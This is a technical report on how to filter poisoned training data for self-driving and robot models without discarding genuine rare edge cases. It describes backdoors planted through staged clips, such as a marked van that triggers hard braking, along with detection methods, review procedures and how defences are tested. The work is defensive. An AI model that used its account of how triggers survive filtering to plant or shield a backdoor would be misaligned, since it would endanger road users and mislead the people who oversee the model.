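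Removing only poisons can still lower a model's accuracy on normal tasks. In two of the TraceGuard tests, Li and colleagues removed just the poisons that the filter had detected and kept every clean example. Accuracy on normal tasks fell from 90% to 70% in one test and from 88% to 70% in the other, though each result comes from a single training run. Staged clips could likewise be useful for training. They make up 100 of the example fleet's 150 clips of a vehicle across the road, so even a perfect filter would leave the model with a third of its examples of that event.

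### How much a few examples can matter

A million clips may seem too many for the loss of a few thousand to matter. The classic evidence that it can comes from image classification. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how far a model's answer on a training picture depends on having seen that very picture:

$$\text{memorisation}=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{picture in training})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{picture left out})$$

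If models label a picture correctly 95% of the time when they have trained on it and 20% of the time when they haven't, its memorisation score is 0.75. A high score means that models don't learn how to label that picture from the rest of the dataset. A training picture's influence on a test picture is the same difference, measured on the test picture.

The researchers estimated these scores for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training picture clearly improved accuracy on a test picture of the same class. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test pictures, and 774 of those depended on a single training picture.

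They then retrained without the training pictures in these pairs, which made up at most 2% of the training set. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set and from 72.1% to 45.4% on the 888 affected pictures. Some of the effect comes from how people assembled the dataset, since the pairs with the strongest influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker influence, and these mostly showed similar objects in separate photographs.

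Feldman's earlier theory explains why a filter has trouble keeping such pictures. A dataset's only example of a rare subgroup can be statistically indistinguishable from an outlier or a labelling error. To do well on rare subgroups, a model therefore has to memorise some useless examples along with the useful ones.

However, filters that compare feature vectors may not treat memorised examples as outliers. When Feldman and Zhang took features from a network trained on all the data, the memorised pictures lay close to others of their class. A feature-based filter might therefore keep genuine rare clips, but it could also keep staged clips that the network has memorised.

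Later work suggests that a rare example can also help with scenes unlike the one it shows. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, prove that a simple linear model can learn certain features from a single appearance each, then predict correctly when several of them occur together for the first time. They also trained small networks to add three handwritten characters, some of which appeared only once in training. Networks that processed each character separately before adding could handle new combinations of two of these rare characters, provided they had memorised the training data. Networks that took in all three images at once did much worse.

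If driving models work this way, deleting the only clip of a loose horse could also weaken the response to a horse in fog or beside a fallen load. This is a large extrapolation from adding digits, and the result for networks that process all three images together shows that the effect depends on how the model is built.

### Collecting and discarding with the same score

Driving companies spend a lot of effort finding the clips that a filter is likely to remove. At Waymo, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, built a system to find unusual vehicles in lidar recordings. It works as follows:

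1. Train a vehicle detector on the 10% of recordings that already have labels.
2. Run it on the other recordings and take a feature vector for every vehicle it finds.
3. Train a second model to estimate $p(x)$, how densely vehicles fill the space around a feature vector $x$.
4. Give each vehicle the score $-\log p(x)$, which is high where vehicles are sparse.
5. Send the highest-scoring vehicles to people for labelling, and let software label the rest.

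The researchers had people label 1,268 vehicles, about 3% of the total. Among those chosen by this score, 31% were longer, wider or taller than seven metres, compared with 2.6% in a random selection. When they ranked already labelled vehicles, the highest scores went to flatbed trailers, a motorcycle under a trailer, and a few wrongly drawn boxes.

A security team could compute the same score and delete the top 3% of clips, but mistakes could do more harm. A person looks at each clip chosen for labelling, so a poor choice wastes only a few minutes, whereas a wrongly deleted clip may have taken thousands of miles of driving to record.

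Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, describe Waymo's public dataset of 4,021 rare driving scenes, which they say occur in less than 0.03% of miles driven. Waymo used automatic rules to pick out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, from 6,391,012 miles of recordings. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which left roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.032% of the original total. If a filter then removed 90% of what remained, Waymo would have to search about 64 million miles to end up with the same amount.

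The rules would also collect staged clips. One flags a vehicle that cuts aggressively across the car's lane, and another flags an oncoming vehicle that crosses the car's path. The marked van in the example fleet could easily match either. The human reviewers remove ordinary scenes, and a van pulled across the road is unusual, so they would have no reason to reject it.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested both uses of such scores on the same data. One dataset contained photographs of land birds and water birds, most against the matching background. Models tend to do badly on the exceptions. A common remedy is to train once, mark the training pictures the model gets wrong, and repeat those pictures in a second round of training. The researchers added poisons, which were wrongly labelled pictures with a trigger, and counted the pictures the method marked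 for repetition.

| Group | Share marked for repetition |
|---|---|
| Poisons | 98.5% |
| Water birds on land (the rarest group) | 94.6% |
| Land birds on water | 36.9% |
| Birds on the matching background | 5.0% |

When the poisons were slightly altered pictures with correct labels, the method marked all of them and 96% of the rarest group. Repeating the poisons strengthened the attacks, in one case raising the success rate from 0% to over 97%. Staged clips might gain less from the method, because they are so alike that the model may fit them quickly. The method would then repeat the loose horse but not the staged clips.

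The defence they tested has the opposite aim. It removes training examples whose gradients are unlike the others'. Accuracy on the worst-off group was 41% when the researchers let the defence remove minority pictures and 55% when they didn't. Combining the two methods didn't solve the problem, because strict filtering left too few minority pictures to repeat and lenient filtering left enough poisons for the repetition to strengthen the attack.

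One way to keep real edge cases is to estimate how rare each kind of example is and protect the rare kinds. *TailedCore* (Jung, Park and colleagues, 2025) does this for factory inspection, where a model learns what defect-free products look like from pictures that include some defective ones. A standard filter, which discards the 15% of image patches that look most like outliers, removed defects but also most of the patches from products with only a few pictures. *TailedCore* estimates how many pictures each product has and puts back the patches from the rare products.

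This step relies on the assumption that every picture of a rare product is free of defects. In the example fleet, it would restore both the 50 clips of animals on the motorway and the 100 clips of the marked van, because both groups are small.

### Recoveries and uncommon methods in robot data

An edge case for a robot arm is often a recovery, as when a cup slips and the operator grasps it again. A robot trained only on smooth demonstrations has no example of what to do after a slip, although its own mistakes will eventually cause one. Other valuable demonstrations show an uncommon but valid method, such as lifting a cup by the rim when the handle faces the wrong way.

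Suppose a company has 1,000 demonstrations of placing a cup on a shelf. In 20 of them the cup slips and the operator recovers, in 30 the operator lifts the cup by the rim, and the other 950 are nearly identical. A filter that removes the most unusual 5% could delete all 50 of the slips and rim lifts. The arm would still do well on most attempts, because most don't involve recovering from a slip or lifting the cup by the rim.

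The damage from filtering would be hard to see in the overall success rate. If a robot arm grasps a cup properly 95% of the time and recovers from 80% of its slips, it succeeds in 99% of attempts. If filtering cuts the recovery rate to 20%, the arm still succeeds in 96% of attempts. A company that recorded only the overall rate might attribute the difference to chance.

Recoveries are particularly likely to be removed because several kinds of filter score them poorly. The slip is jerky, the camera records the cup at an odd angle, and the operator's next movement differs from what the model predicts at that stage of the task. A filter that scores whole episodes by their worst moment will delete the correction along with the slip. Scoring shorter stretches would let the company discard the slip and keep the correction, as long as the remaining stretch still begins with the cup in the wrong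 position.

A staged robot clip could closely resemble a genuine safety stop. If someone slides a striped box into the arm's path and the operator stops the arm, the recording is much like one where the operator stops for a colleague reaching across the table. Deleting both would remove examples of safety stops that the company badly needs.

The uncommon method can also be the better one. In the recycling-bin task from Agia and colleagues' *CUPID*, the arm succeeded only after influence scores shifted its training towards the less common pick-and-place demonstrations.

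### When removing rare data helps

Some rare clips aren't worth protecting. Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects, which have too few examples in the training data, from hard ones, which remain ambiguous however many examples the model is trained on. A lorry 70 metres away that reflects only a few laser points is hard, and adding more clips of distant lorries won't help the model much.

In one test, researchers used the true labels to select vehicles that the detector got wrong or was unsure of. After retraining on these, the detector scored 0.341 on large vehicles on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below the 0.355 it reached with the same number of vehicles chosen at random. Excluding distant vehicles and those with few laser points worked better. It raised the share of large vehicles from 14% to 25% in a selection based on disagreement between five detectors.

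Memorised pictures are also a mix of useful and useless ones. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing as many random pictures lowered it by 2.6. The memorised pictures therefore helped accuracy only slightly more on average, probably because many were ambiguous or mislabelled.

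Adding rare driving clips doesn't always bring a large gain either. Xu and colleagues scored predicted paths on a scale from 4 to 10, and training on their rare scenes raised one model's score from 7.14 to 7.22. The floor of 4 compresses differences in score, and averaging over many kinds of scene could hide a larger gain in some of them.

Robot experiments, including those in *CUPID*, show directly that removing demonstrations can improve a policy. But *CUPID* chose which demonstrations to remove by their estimated effect on success, not by how unusual they were. The reason to remove a clip is generally a specific fault, such as a wrong label, an unreadable scene, a harmful action or being a near-copy of another clip. If ten of the fleet's 50 animal clips show the same deer, filmed by ten cars in a queue, nine of them can be removed with little loss. The only clip of a horse has none of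 these faults, so deleting it for being unusual reduces coverage with no benefit.

### Measuring the loss by kind of event

The loss may barely show in an overall score. Suppose the example fleet's company tests its model on 100,000 clips with the same mix as the training data. The test set then has about 1,000 rare clips, or five for each of the 200 kinds of event. If filtering makes the model fail every test clip for 20 of those kinds, that adds at most 100 failures and lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

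Waymo's vehicle detectors show the same thing with real data. Jiang and colleagues compared a detector trained on fully labelled recordings with one whose labels came mostly from software. The two were about equally good on regular-sized vehicles, but on large ones the detector trained on fully labelled recordings scored 60% and the other 44%. Regular-sized vehicles made up 96% of the total, so a single score for all vehicles would mostly have reflected those.

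The cheapest measurement needs no retraining. A company can count what share of each kind of event the filter removes, as Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did for their groups of pictures. In the example fleet, the report might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Kind of event | Clips before | Clips removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 989,900 | 7,919 | 0.8% |
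| Animal on the motorway | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| Load falling off a lorry | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Vehicle across the road, not staged | 50 | 45 | 90% |

A large gap between the rows shows that the filter is removing edge cases rather than a cross-section of the data. The counts don't show how much the model's performance drops, since it may still learn to brake for animals from nine varied clips, or from clips of other obstacles. To measure that, the company has to retrain the model and test it on each kind of event separately. The lowest of these results, called worst-group accuracy, is useful to report alongside the average.

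Separate tests need many more rare clips than an ordinary test set contains. If the model handles 90% of animal scenes correctly, the standard error is about 13 percentage points for a test on five scenes and about 4 for a test on 50. Even then, with 200 kinds and a threshold of two standard errors, about five kinds would seem to get worse by chance alone. Training a second model after removing the same number of clips at random gives a fairer comparison, because it separates the effect of losing particular clips from the effect of having less data.

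The company also needs to know what kind of event each clip shows, but *VLMine* (2024) notes that public driving benchmarks lack labels detailed enough for this. Researchers have therefore used an object's size to estimate its rarity. This method counts large vehicles and short pedestrians as rare, but misses an adult of ordinary height in a carnival costume. *VLMine* instead describes images with keywords and looks for uncommon keywords. The company could use such keywords to sort its clips by event, though it would have to check how often they are wrong.

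Broad categories can hide losses, just as an overall average can. Xu and colleagues sort their scenes into 11 groups, and the one for foreign objects includes animals, broken glass, flooded roads and roadside fires. If such a group had 1,000 clips and a filter deleted all 50 that showed animals, it would lose only 5% of its clips. Splitting the group further would reveal the loss but leave fewer test clips in each part.

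The measure of success needs care too. A common one is the distance between the predicted path and the path the driver took, but in an emergency there may be several good responses. For the Waymo dataset, trained raters therefore gave three possible paths in each scene a score of up to 10. A predicted path earns the full score of a rated path if it stays close enough to it, and less as it moves away:

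$$\text{score}=s\times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

Here $s$ is the raters' score, and $d$ is the larger of two ratios, the sideways and lengthways distances from the rated path, each divided by the distance permitted in that direction. Three seconds ahead, a fast car may be up to one metre to the side of the rated path without losing points. If the nearest path is rated 10, a prediction 0.8 metres to the side scores 10 and one 1.2 metres to the side scores 6.3. The program takes the best result over the three rated paths, averages it over two moments, and raises anything below 4 to 4.

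The two measures can rank models differently. Among the models that outside teams submitted, one had nearly the smallest average distance from the driver's path but a lower rater-based score than most of the others. A company that measured only distance could therefore misjudge what filtering had done to its edge cases, even if it looked at each kind of event separately.

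## Setting up a filter and testing it

No score can settle whether someone staged a clip, so a company should use scores to choose what people look at and leave the deleting to people. A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. State which poisons the filter should catch.
2. Build a reference set of trusted clips that covers rare events.
3. Score every clip with more than one method.
4. Group the flagged clips by site, time, vehicle and recurring object.
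5. Have people review the groups, using records from outside the dataset.
6. Keep, down-weight, set aside or delete each group.
7. Retrain the model and compare results for each kind of event.

The evidence for these steps comes from studies of single parts, nearly all of them on edited images.

### Deciding what to look for

The company first needs to decide which poisons the filter should cover, because different poisons need different checks. Checksums and label review deal with tampering, but only the later steps can find staged clips. It also helps to write down what the attacker could plausibly do, such as "up to 200 clips from at most three sites within three months". These limits determine how small a group of clips reviewers must examine and how the company should test the filter.

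*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes fault tree analysis, which safety engineers already use to list dangerous outcomes. The analysis starts from a hazard and works back to its causes, including gaps in the training data. Here the hazard might be "the car brakes hard for a parked vehicle on a fast road", and one possible cause is that an object appears in the training clips only when the car is braking. The finished tree gives the company a short list of actions to worry about, such as hard braking, swerving or an arm dropping its load, and the company can begin with clips that have those labels.

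### A trusted reference set

Many filters compare clips with a set that the defender believes is clean, and they fail badly if it isn't. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested one detector with 100 reference images. It caught 99.95% of the poisons when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one of them was a poison. They also tested a defence that tries to remove a backdoor from a trained model. Eight poisons among its 1,000 reference images raised the attack's success rate from 13% to 82%.

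People can't reliably pick out clean images. Zeng and colleagues found that inspectors were good at spotting wrong labels, though they missed some. When the labels were correct and the images slightly altered, the inspectors did about as well as random selection. *SAGE* reports that the study's 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of these poisons.

META-SIFT chooses the clean images automatically. It searches for a split of the dataset in which a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, assuming that poisons differ from clean data. The selected images contained no poisons under a wide range of attacks. But a driving model trained on ordinary clips would also do badly on clips of a loose horse, so META-SIFT would probably exclude them from the reference set. It might well include the staged clips, since their label, braking for a blocked road, is easy to predict.

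A company that wants rare events in its reference set also risks including staged clips. Suppose the company in our example picks five clips for each of its fleet's 200 kinds of rare event, or 1,000 in all. Of the 150 clips of "vehicle across the road", 100 are staged, so five random picks will include at least one staged clip 99.6% of the time.

Taking no more than one clip from each site greatly lowers the risk. If the 50 genuine clips come from 50 sites, a company that picks 5 of the 51 sites at random has about a 10% chance of including the staged one. The company can lower the risk further by accepting only events that an outside record confirms, such as a police report, a breakdown service's log or a notice of roadworks. At 20 minutes per clip, checking 1,000 clips would take about 330 hours, but the company can use the set for many training runs.

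### Searching from a few confirmed poisons

How much does this balance matter? *SAGE* provides the best measurement. Its method needs a few confirmed poisons as well as clean examples, and it looks for training images that resemble the poisons. It works with feature vectors from a network trained on a separate image collection. For each image $i$ it estimates the probability of poisoning as

$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

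Here $G$ is the verified set, and $g_j$ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image. The similarity $s_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and $\tau$ controls how much more weight the most similar examples get. The method removes an image if the result is at least 0.5.

The method used only 22 verified images from CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. The poisons were altered pictures with correct labels, designed to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. On average, the method found at least 480 of 500 poisons (96% recall), and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time. On a larger collection with 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisons. It also cut the success rates of four backdoor attacks with correct labels from 90–94% to 13–46%.

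The method wrongly removed about 180–220 clean images when the clean references were spread evenly over the classes, and about 1,500–2,200 when they were chosen at random. With random references, it also needed about five confirmed poisons instead of two to reach a similar recall. The main results in the same paper imply that the balanced version wrongly removed more clean images, between about 270 and 505, so the size of the benefit is less certain than the benefit itself.

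The feature vectors from the example fleet show why balance helps. Suppose $\tau$ is 13 and the verified set holds one staged clip, at (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), and one clean motorway clip, at (0.1, 0.9, 0.4). The genuine clip of a lorry stuck across the road, at (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), scores 0.9997, so the method removes it. If the company adds a verified clip just like it to the clean references, the lorry clip's score drops to 0.496 and the method keeps it. Another staged clip scores 0.503, so the method still removes it, but only just.

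Nobody has tested this method on staged clips. The clips' similarity to one another should help, although *SAGE* warns that more varied poisons could escape detection. The main limitation is that someone has to confirm a staged clip first. A company could therefore use the method late in the procedure, to find more clips after reviewers have confirmed one group.

### Scoring and grouping

Using several scoring methods makes sense because they fail in different ways. Staged clips from one site are so alike that a method will often flag nearly all of them or nearly none. If each of two methods independently catches a given staged group 60% of the time, at least one catches it 84% of the time, while both catch it only 36% of the time. The company should therefore examine whatever either method flags. If each has a false-positive rate of 1%, they will flag up to about 20,000 clean clips between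 them, too many to review one by one.

Grouping the clips makes the work manageable. A program can link two clips if they share at least two of four properties: the site, the period, the vehicle, and a recurring object such as the marking. Requiring only one would link every clip from a busy junction. Requiring two still links clips of the marked van if the attacker drives it to another road in the same month.

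This example uses the filter from the previous section, which flagged 90 staged clips and 9,999 clean ones. The number of groups and the review times below are assumptions.

| | Clip by clip | By group |
|---|---|---|
| Items to review | 10,089 | 400 |
| Minutes per item | 3 | 15 |
| Total time | 504 hours | 100 hours |
| How the staged clips appear | 90 separate cases | One case |

Reviewing by group takes less time overall, even though each group gets five times as long as a single clip, and this would hold for up to about 2,000 groups. The real number of groups could be higher, because many flagged clips won't match any other. The company can leave most of these single clips in the training data, since one clip is unlikely to affect a model much. In doing so, it accepts some risk from an attacker who never uses the same place or vehicle twice.

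The larger benefit is that reviewers see the 90 staged clips side by side. If the repetition makes them suspicious, they can search the whole dataset for the same site and marking, which should find the ten staged clips the filter missed. Finding those ten matters because, in the face-recognition test by Dao and colleagues, about ten leftover poisons kept the attack fully effective.

Privacy rules complicate the matching. Abbaspour and colleagues note that companies have to remove or replace details that identify people, and number plates are an obvious example. Blurring every plate removes the easiest way to recognise a returning vehicle, but replacing each plate with a code that stays the same for that vehicle hides the number and still lets a program link the clips.

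### Corroboration from other places

For each group, reviewers should look for independent recordings of the same kind of event, made at other sites by other fleet cars, with other vehicles in view. For example, the 50 genuine clips of vehicles across the road show that such events happen without anyone arranging them. With those clips, the company can also remove the suspicious group and still have examples of the event.

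Reviewers can't tell from recordings of the event whether the marking is a trigger. To find out, they need clips of the marked van elsewhere, ideally parked or in normal traffic while fleet cars drive past.

Finding no such recordings is stronger evidence when the company should expect more of them. If these events occur independently and the fleet would normally have recorded five elsewhere on average, the chance of finding none is $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. If the expected number is only 0.5, the chance is 61%, and the company learns almost nothing from finding none.

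The expected number can be low for many innocent reasons. A tidal road or an unusual level crossing may exist in only one place. The fleet may have just started driving in a new country. Some events are so rare that the company has only one recording, as with the horse. Earlier data selection may also have discarded similar recordings. A robot company may have only one customer with a certain kind of conveyor. In these cases, reviewers need other information, which they might get by phoning the site's owner.

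### What to do with each group

Reviewers should see a map, a timeline, a sample of clips and any outside records, but not the filter's scores, which could influence their judgement. They then have four options.

| Decision | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Keep | Outside records confirm the event, or the recurring object often appears elsewhere in normal traffic |
| Down-weight | The event is plausible, but one site supplies most of the clips |
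| Set aside | The records conflict, or an investigation is still open |
| Delete from the training set | Someone has confirmed the staging, or the clips have a separate fault such as a wrong label |

Down-weighting makes a clip count for less in training. In the example fleet, 100 of the 150 clips of a vehicle across the road are staged, or 67%. If each staged clip has a weight of 0.05, the 100 count as five, or 9% of the weighted total. Training still includes a little of a real depot's vans, and one site can't dominate. But five clips' worth of weight may be enough to teach the model the wrong rule, so the company has to test it after retraining.

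Setting clips aside is usually better than deleting them when the evidence is uncertain. In the earlier example, the lopsided record left staging 50 times less likely than a real depot. Suppose reviewers then find that no registered firm uses the marking. If that is true of one real depot in ten and of nearly every staging, staging is now only five times less likely. This justifies keeping the clips out of the next training run and sending someone to look at the site, but not destroying recordings that are probably still genuine. Even after confirming an attack, the company should keep a separate copy for investigators.

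After retraining, the company should compare the new model with the old one for each kind of event. It should also test scenes suggested by the review, such as the marked van parked, the same van with its marking covered, and a lorry with the same marking. If the model brakes for the parked van only when the marking is visible, the backdoor is still there. If it no longer brakes for unmarked vehicles across the road, the filter has removed too much. Several training runs are better than one because separately trained models may learn different rules from the same clips.

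### Testing the filter with harmless staged scenes

None of the driving and robot studies tested a filter on real staged scenes with accurate labels. A company can run such a test on a closed site, using its own drivers and objects that do no damage if a car hits them. The following design avoids the main weaknesses of the published tests.

1. Stage about 20 different scenes, each with its own object and action, and record each one many times. Twenty scenes tell the company more than 2,000 clips of one scene, because a filter may catch all the clips of a scene or none.
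2. Pair each staged scene with a genuine group that shows the same action, has about the same number of clips and has an outside record to confirm it.
3. Record ordinary driving and unrelated braking on the closed site as well. Otherwise, the filter may simply recognise the site.
4. Give the list of staged clips to one person who takes no part in the filtering. The engineers fix their thresholds before they see any results, and the reviewers don't know how many groups are staged.
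5. Include some batches without staged clips, to measure what the filter and the reviewers remove when there is nothing to find.
6. Train one model with the filter and one without, and test both on each object in a harmless position.

The poisoning rate should be close to what an attacker could achieve. At the example fleet's rate of 0.01%, a test set of 50,000 clips would contain only five staged ones, too few to form a clear group. Adding 100 instead would raise the rate to 0.2% and make them easier to detect, so it is better to use all the training data. To save computation, the company can add all 20 scenes at once, with 100 clips each, which keeps each scene at about 0.01% although the total is about 0.2%. It should then test a few scenes alone, since the presence of 20 planted groups may change how a filter ranks each one.

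The results will still be rough. A filter that finds 12 of 20 scenes has a recall of 60%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. A more useful measurement is how often the filter ranks the staged group in each pair as more suspicious than its genuine partner. A filter that can't tell them apart will do so about half the time, and has only about a 2% chance of doing so in 15 or more of 20 pairs.

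The test needs the model trained without the filter because correctly labelled poisons often have no effect. If that model ignores the parked object, the company can use the scene to test whether the filter detects staging, but not whether it prevents a backdoor. The company should keep all test clips and test models separate from its products, and never install a test model in a vehicle on public roads.

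A second round, in which the staging team knows how the filter works, would show how much protection depends on secrecy. Several results from either round should make a company distrust its filter:

| Sign of failure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It removes about as many clips when nothing is staged | It discards a fixed share of the data |
| It flags ordinary driving from the closed site | It has learned to recognise the site |
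| Recall collapses when the rate falls from 1% to 0.01% | It needs poisons to be common |
| It removes most clips of some rare events | It treats unusual clips as suspicious |
| The trigger still works after most staged clips are gone | The remaining clips are enough to teach it |
| Reviewers reject staged and genuine groups equally often | They lack the outside records they need |
| A new training run gives a very different ranking | The scores are too noisy to rely on |

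### Limiting what the model can do

A company can also limit the effect of poisons without finding them. Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues do this in *BADControl* (2026) for controllers, the short formulas that turn a target distance or lane position into braking and steering. Engineers tune a controller's few parameters from logged driving data. After the researchers altered such logs, certain speed changes by a vehicle ahead could make a simulated car crash into the car in front. With harder acceleration, it crashed every time. The same manoeuvres caused no crashes with untampered controllers.

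The simpler defence penalises large parameters, which should keep the controller from overreacting. In one distance-keeping controller, it cut the maximum amplification of a disturbance from about 1.5 times to 1.1 times. In another type of controller, it had no effect, and the maximum stayed at about 5.2 times.

The stronger defence puts a limit on the amplification itself. It assumes that the true data lie close to the logged data $D$, and it looks for parameters $K$ that perform well on the log and stay within the limit for every dataset nearby:

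$$\min_K L(K)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(K;\,D+\Delta)\le\gamma\ \text{ for every }\Delta\text{ with }\|\Delta\|_{\max}\le\varepsilon$$

The cost $L$ measures performance on the log, $F$ is the greatest amplification, and $\gamma$ is the limit. The change $\Delta$ can alter every measurement by up to $\varepsilon$. A theorem from control theory reduces the infinitely many possible changes to a single condition that a computer can check. Burbano and colleagues report that, with this defence, attackers could not cause crashes in several simulations. They show one result in detail, a plot in which the protected controller, tuned on poisoned data, responds much like one tuned on clean data.

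The guarantee covers small errors in measurements, so it doesn't extend to staged clips, which add whole scenes with accurate measurements. The proof also depends on a simple linear description of the vehicle, which a large driving model doesn't have.

A company can still apply the idea by limiting the model's actions from outside. A separate program could allow hard braking only when lidar or radar detects something in the car's path. At 30 metres per second, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. If the lane is clear for that distance plus a margin, the program could cap braking at 2 metres per second squared. The car would then slow gently beside the marked van instead of making an emergency stop. The cap has a drawback too, because it could stop a good model from braking hard for a child who is about to step off the kerb but is not yet in the lane.

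*BADControl* also shows why a company shouldn't depend on automated searches for dangerous behaviour. The researchers ran such a search for more than 15 hours on each of two poisoned controllers, trying to provoke a crash. In 30 runs per controller, it found one crash with the first and none with the second. At each moment, the search looked for the action that brought the cars closest to a collision, but the trigger requires them to move apart first.

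### What official guidance covers

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes cleaning training data as more effective when poisons make up a fairly large share of the data and less effective against stealthy attacks. It also repeats Khaddaj and colleagues' finding that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from natural features without further assumptions. One early method in the taxonomy leaves out any example that lowers the model's accuracy, but a staged clip could easily pass that test.

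NIST also recommends access controls and records that prove where data came from and that nobody has changed it. Signed recordings would provide that proof, but a staged clip would also carry a valid signature, so signing can't replace a filter. Releasing a new model gradually, starting with a few vehicles, would limit the damage if a backdoor got through. For attacks discovered after release, the taxonomy includes methods for tracing the behaviour back to the training examples behind it.

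The real incidents that NIST lists involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware-scanning service. Each kept learning from material that outsiders sent in after its release. Vehicle and robot fleets also keep collecting new data, so a company has to filter again before each retraining.

For cars, the most relevant document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually cited as ISO/PAS 8800. It covers datasets from safety analysis to maintenance, and the collection of field data for retraining, but none of its clause titles mentions cleaning or poisoning. Its stated scope is dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Deliberate attacks are not mentioned there, though a backdoor could still be covered as a cause of inadequate outputs. The document says the technology is too varied and changes too fast for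 detailed requirements, so each company has to make its own case that its system is safe.

As Abbaspour and colleagues describe them, some of the dataset properties in the ISO document apply directly to filtering. Independence means that information must not leak between training and test data. They warn against placing neighbouring video frames in both, or taking all data from the same streets. A company that already sorts its clips by place and time to prevent this can use the same information to group suspicious clips. Completeness requires the data to cover safety-critical situations, and a filter that removes 41 of 50 animal clips could violate it. Traceability is a reason to log each removal with the score, the reviewer's decision and the outside evidence, so that the company can restore the clips if the marked vans turn out to belong to a real depot.
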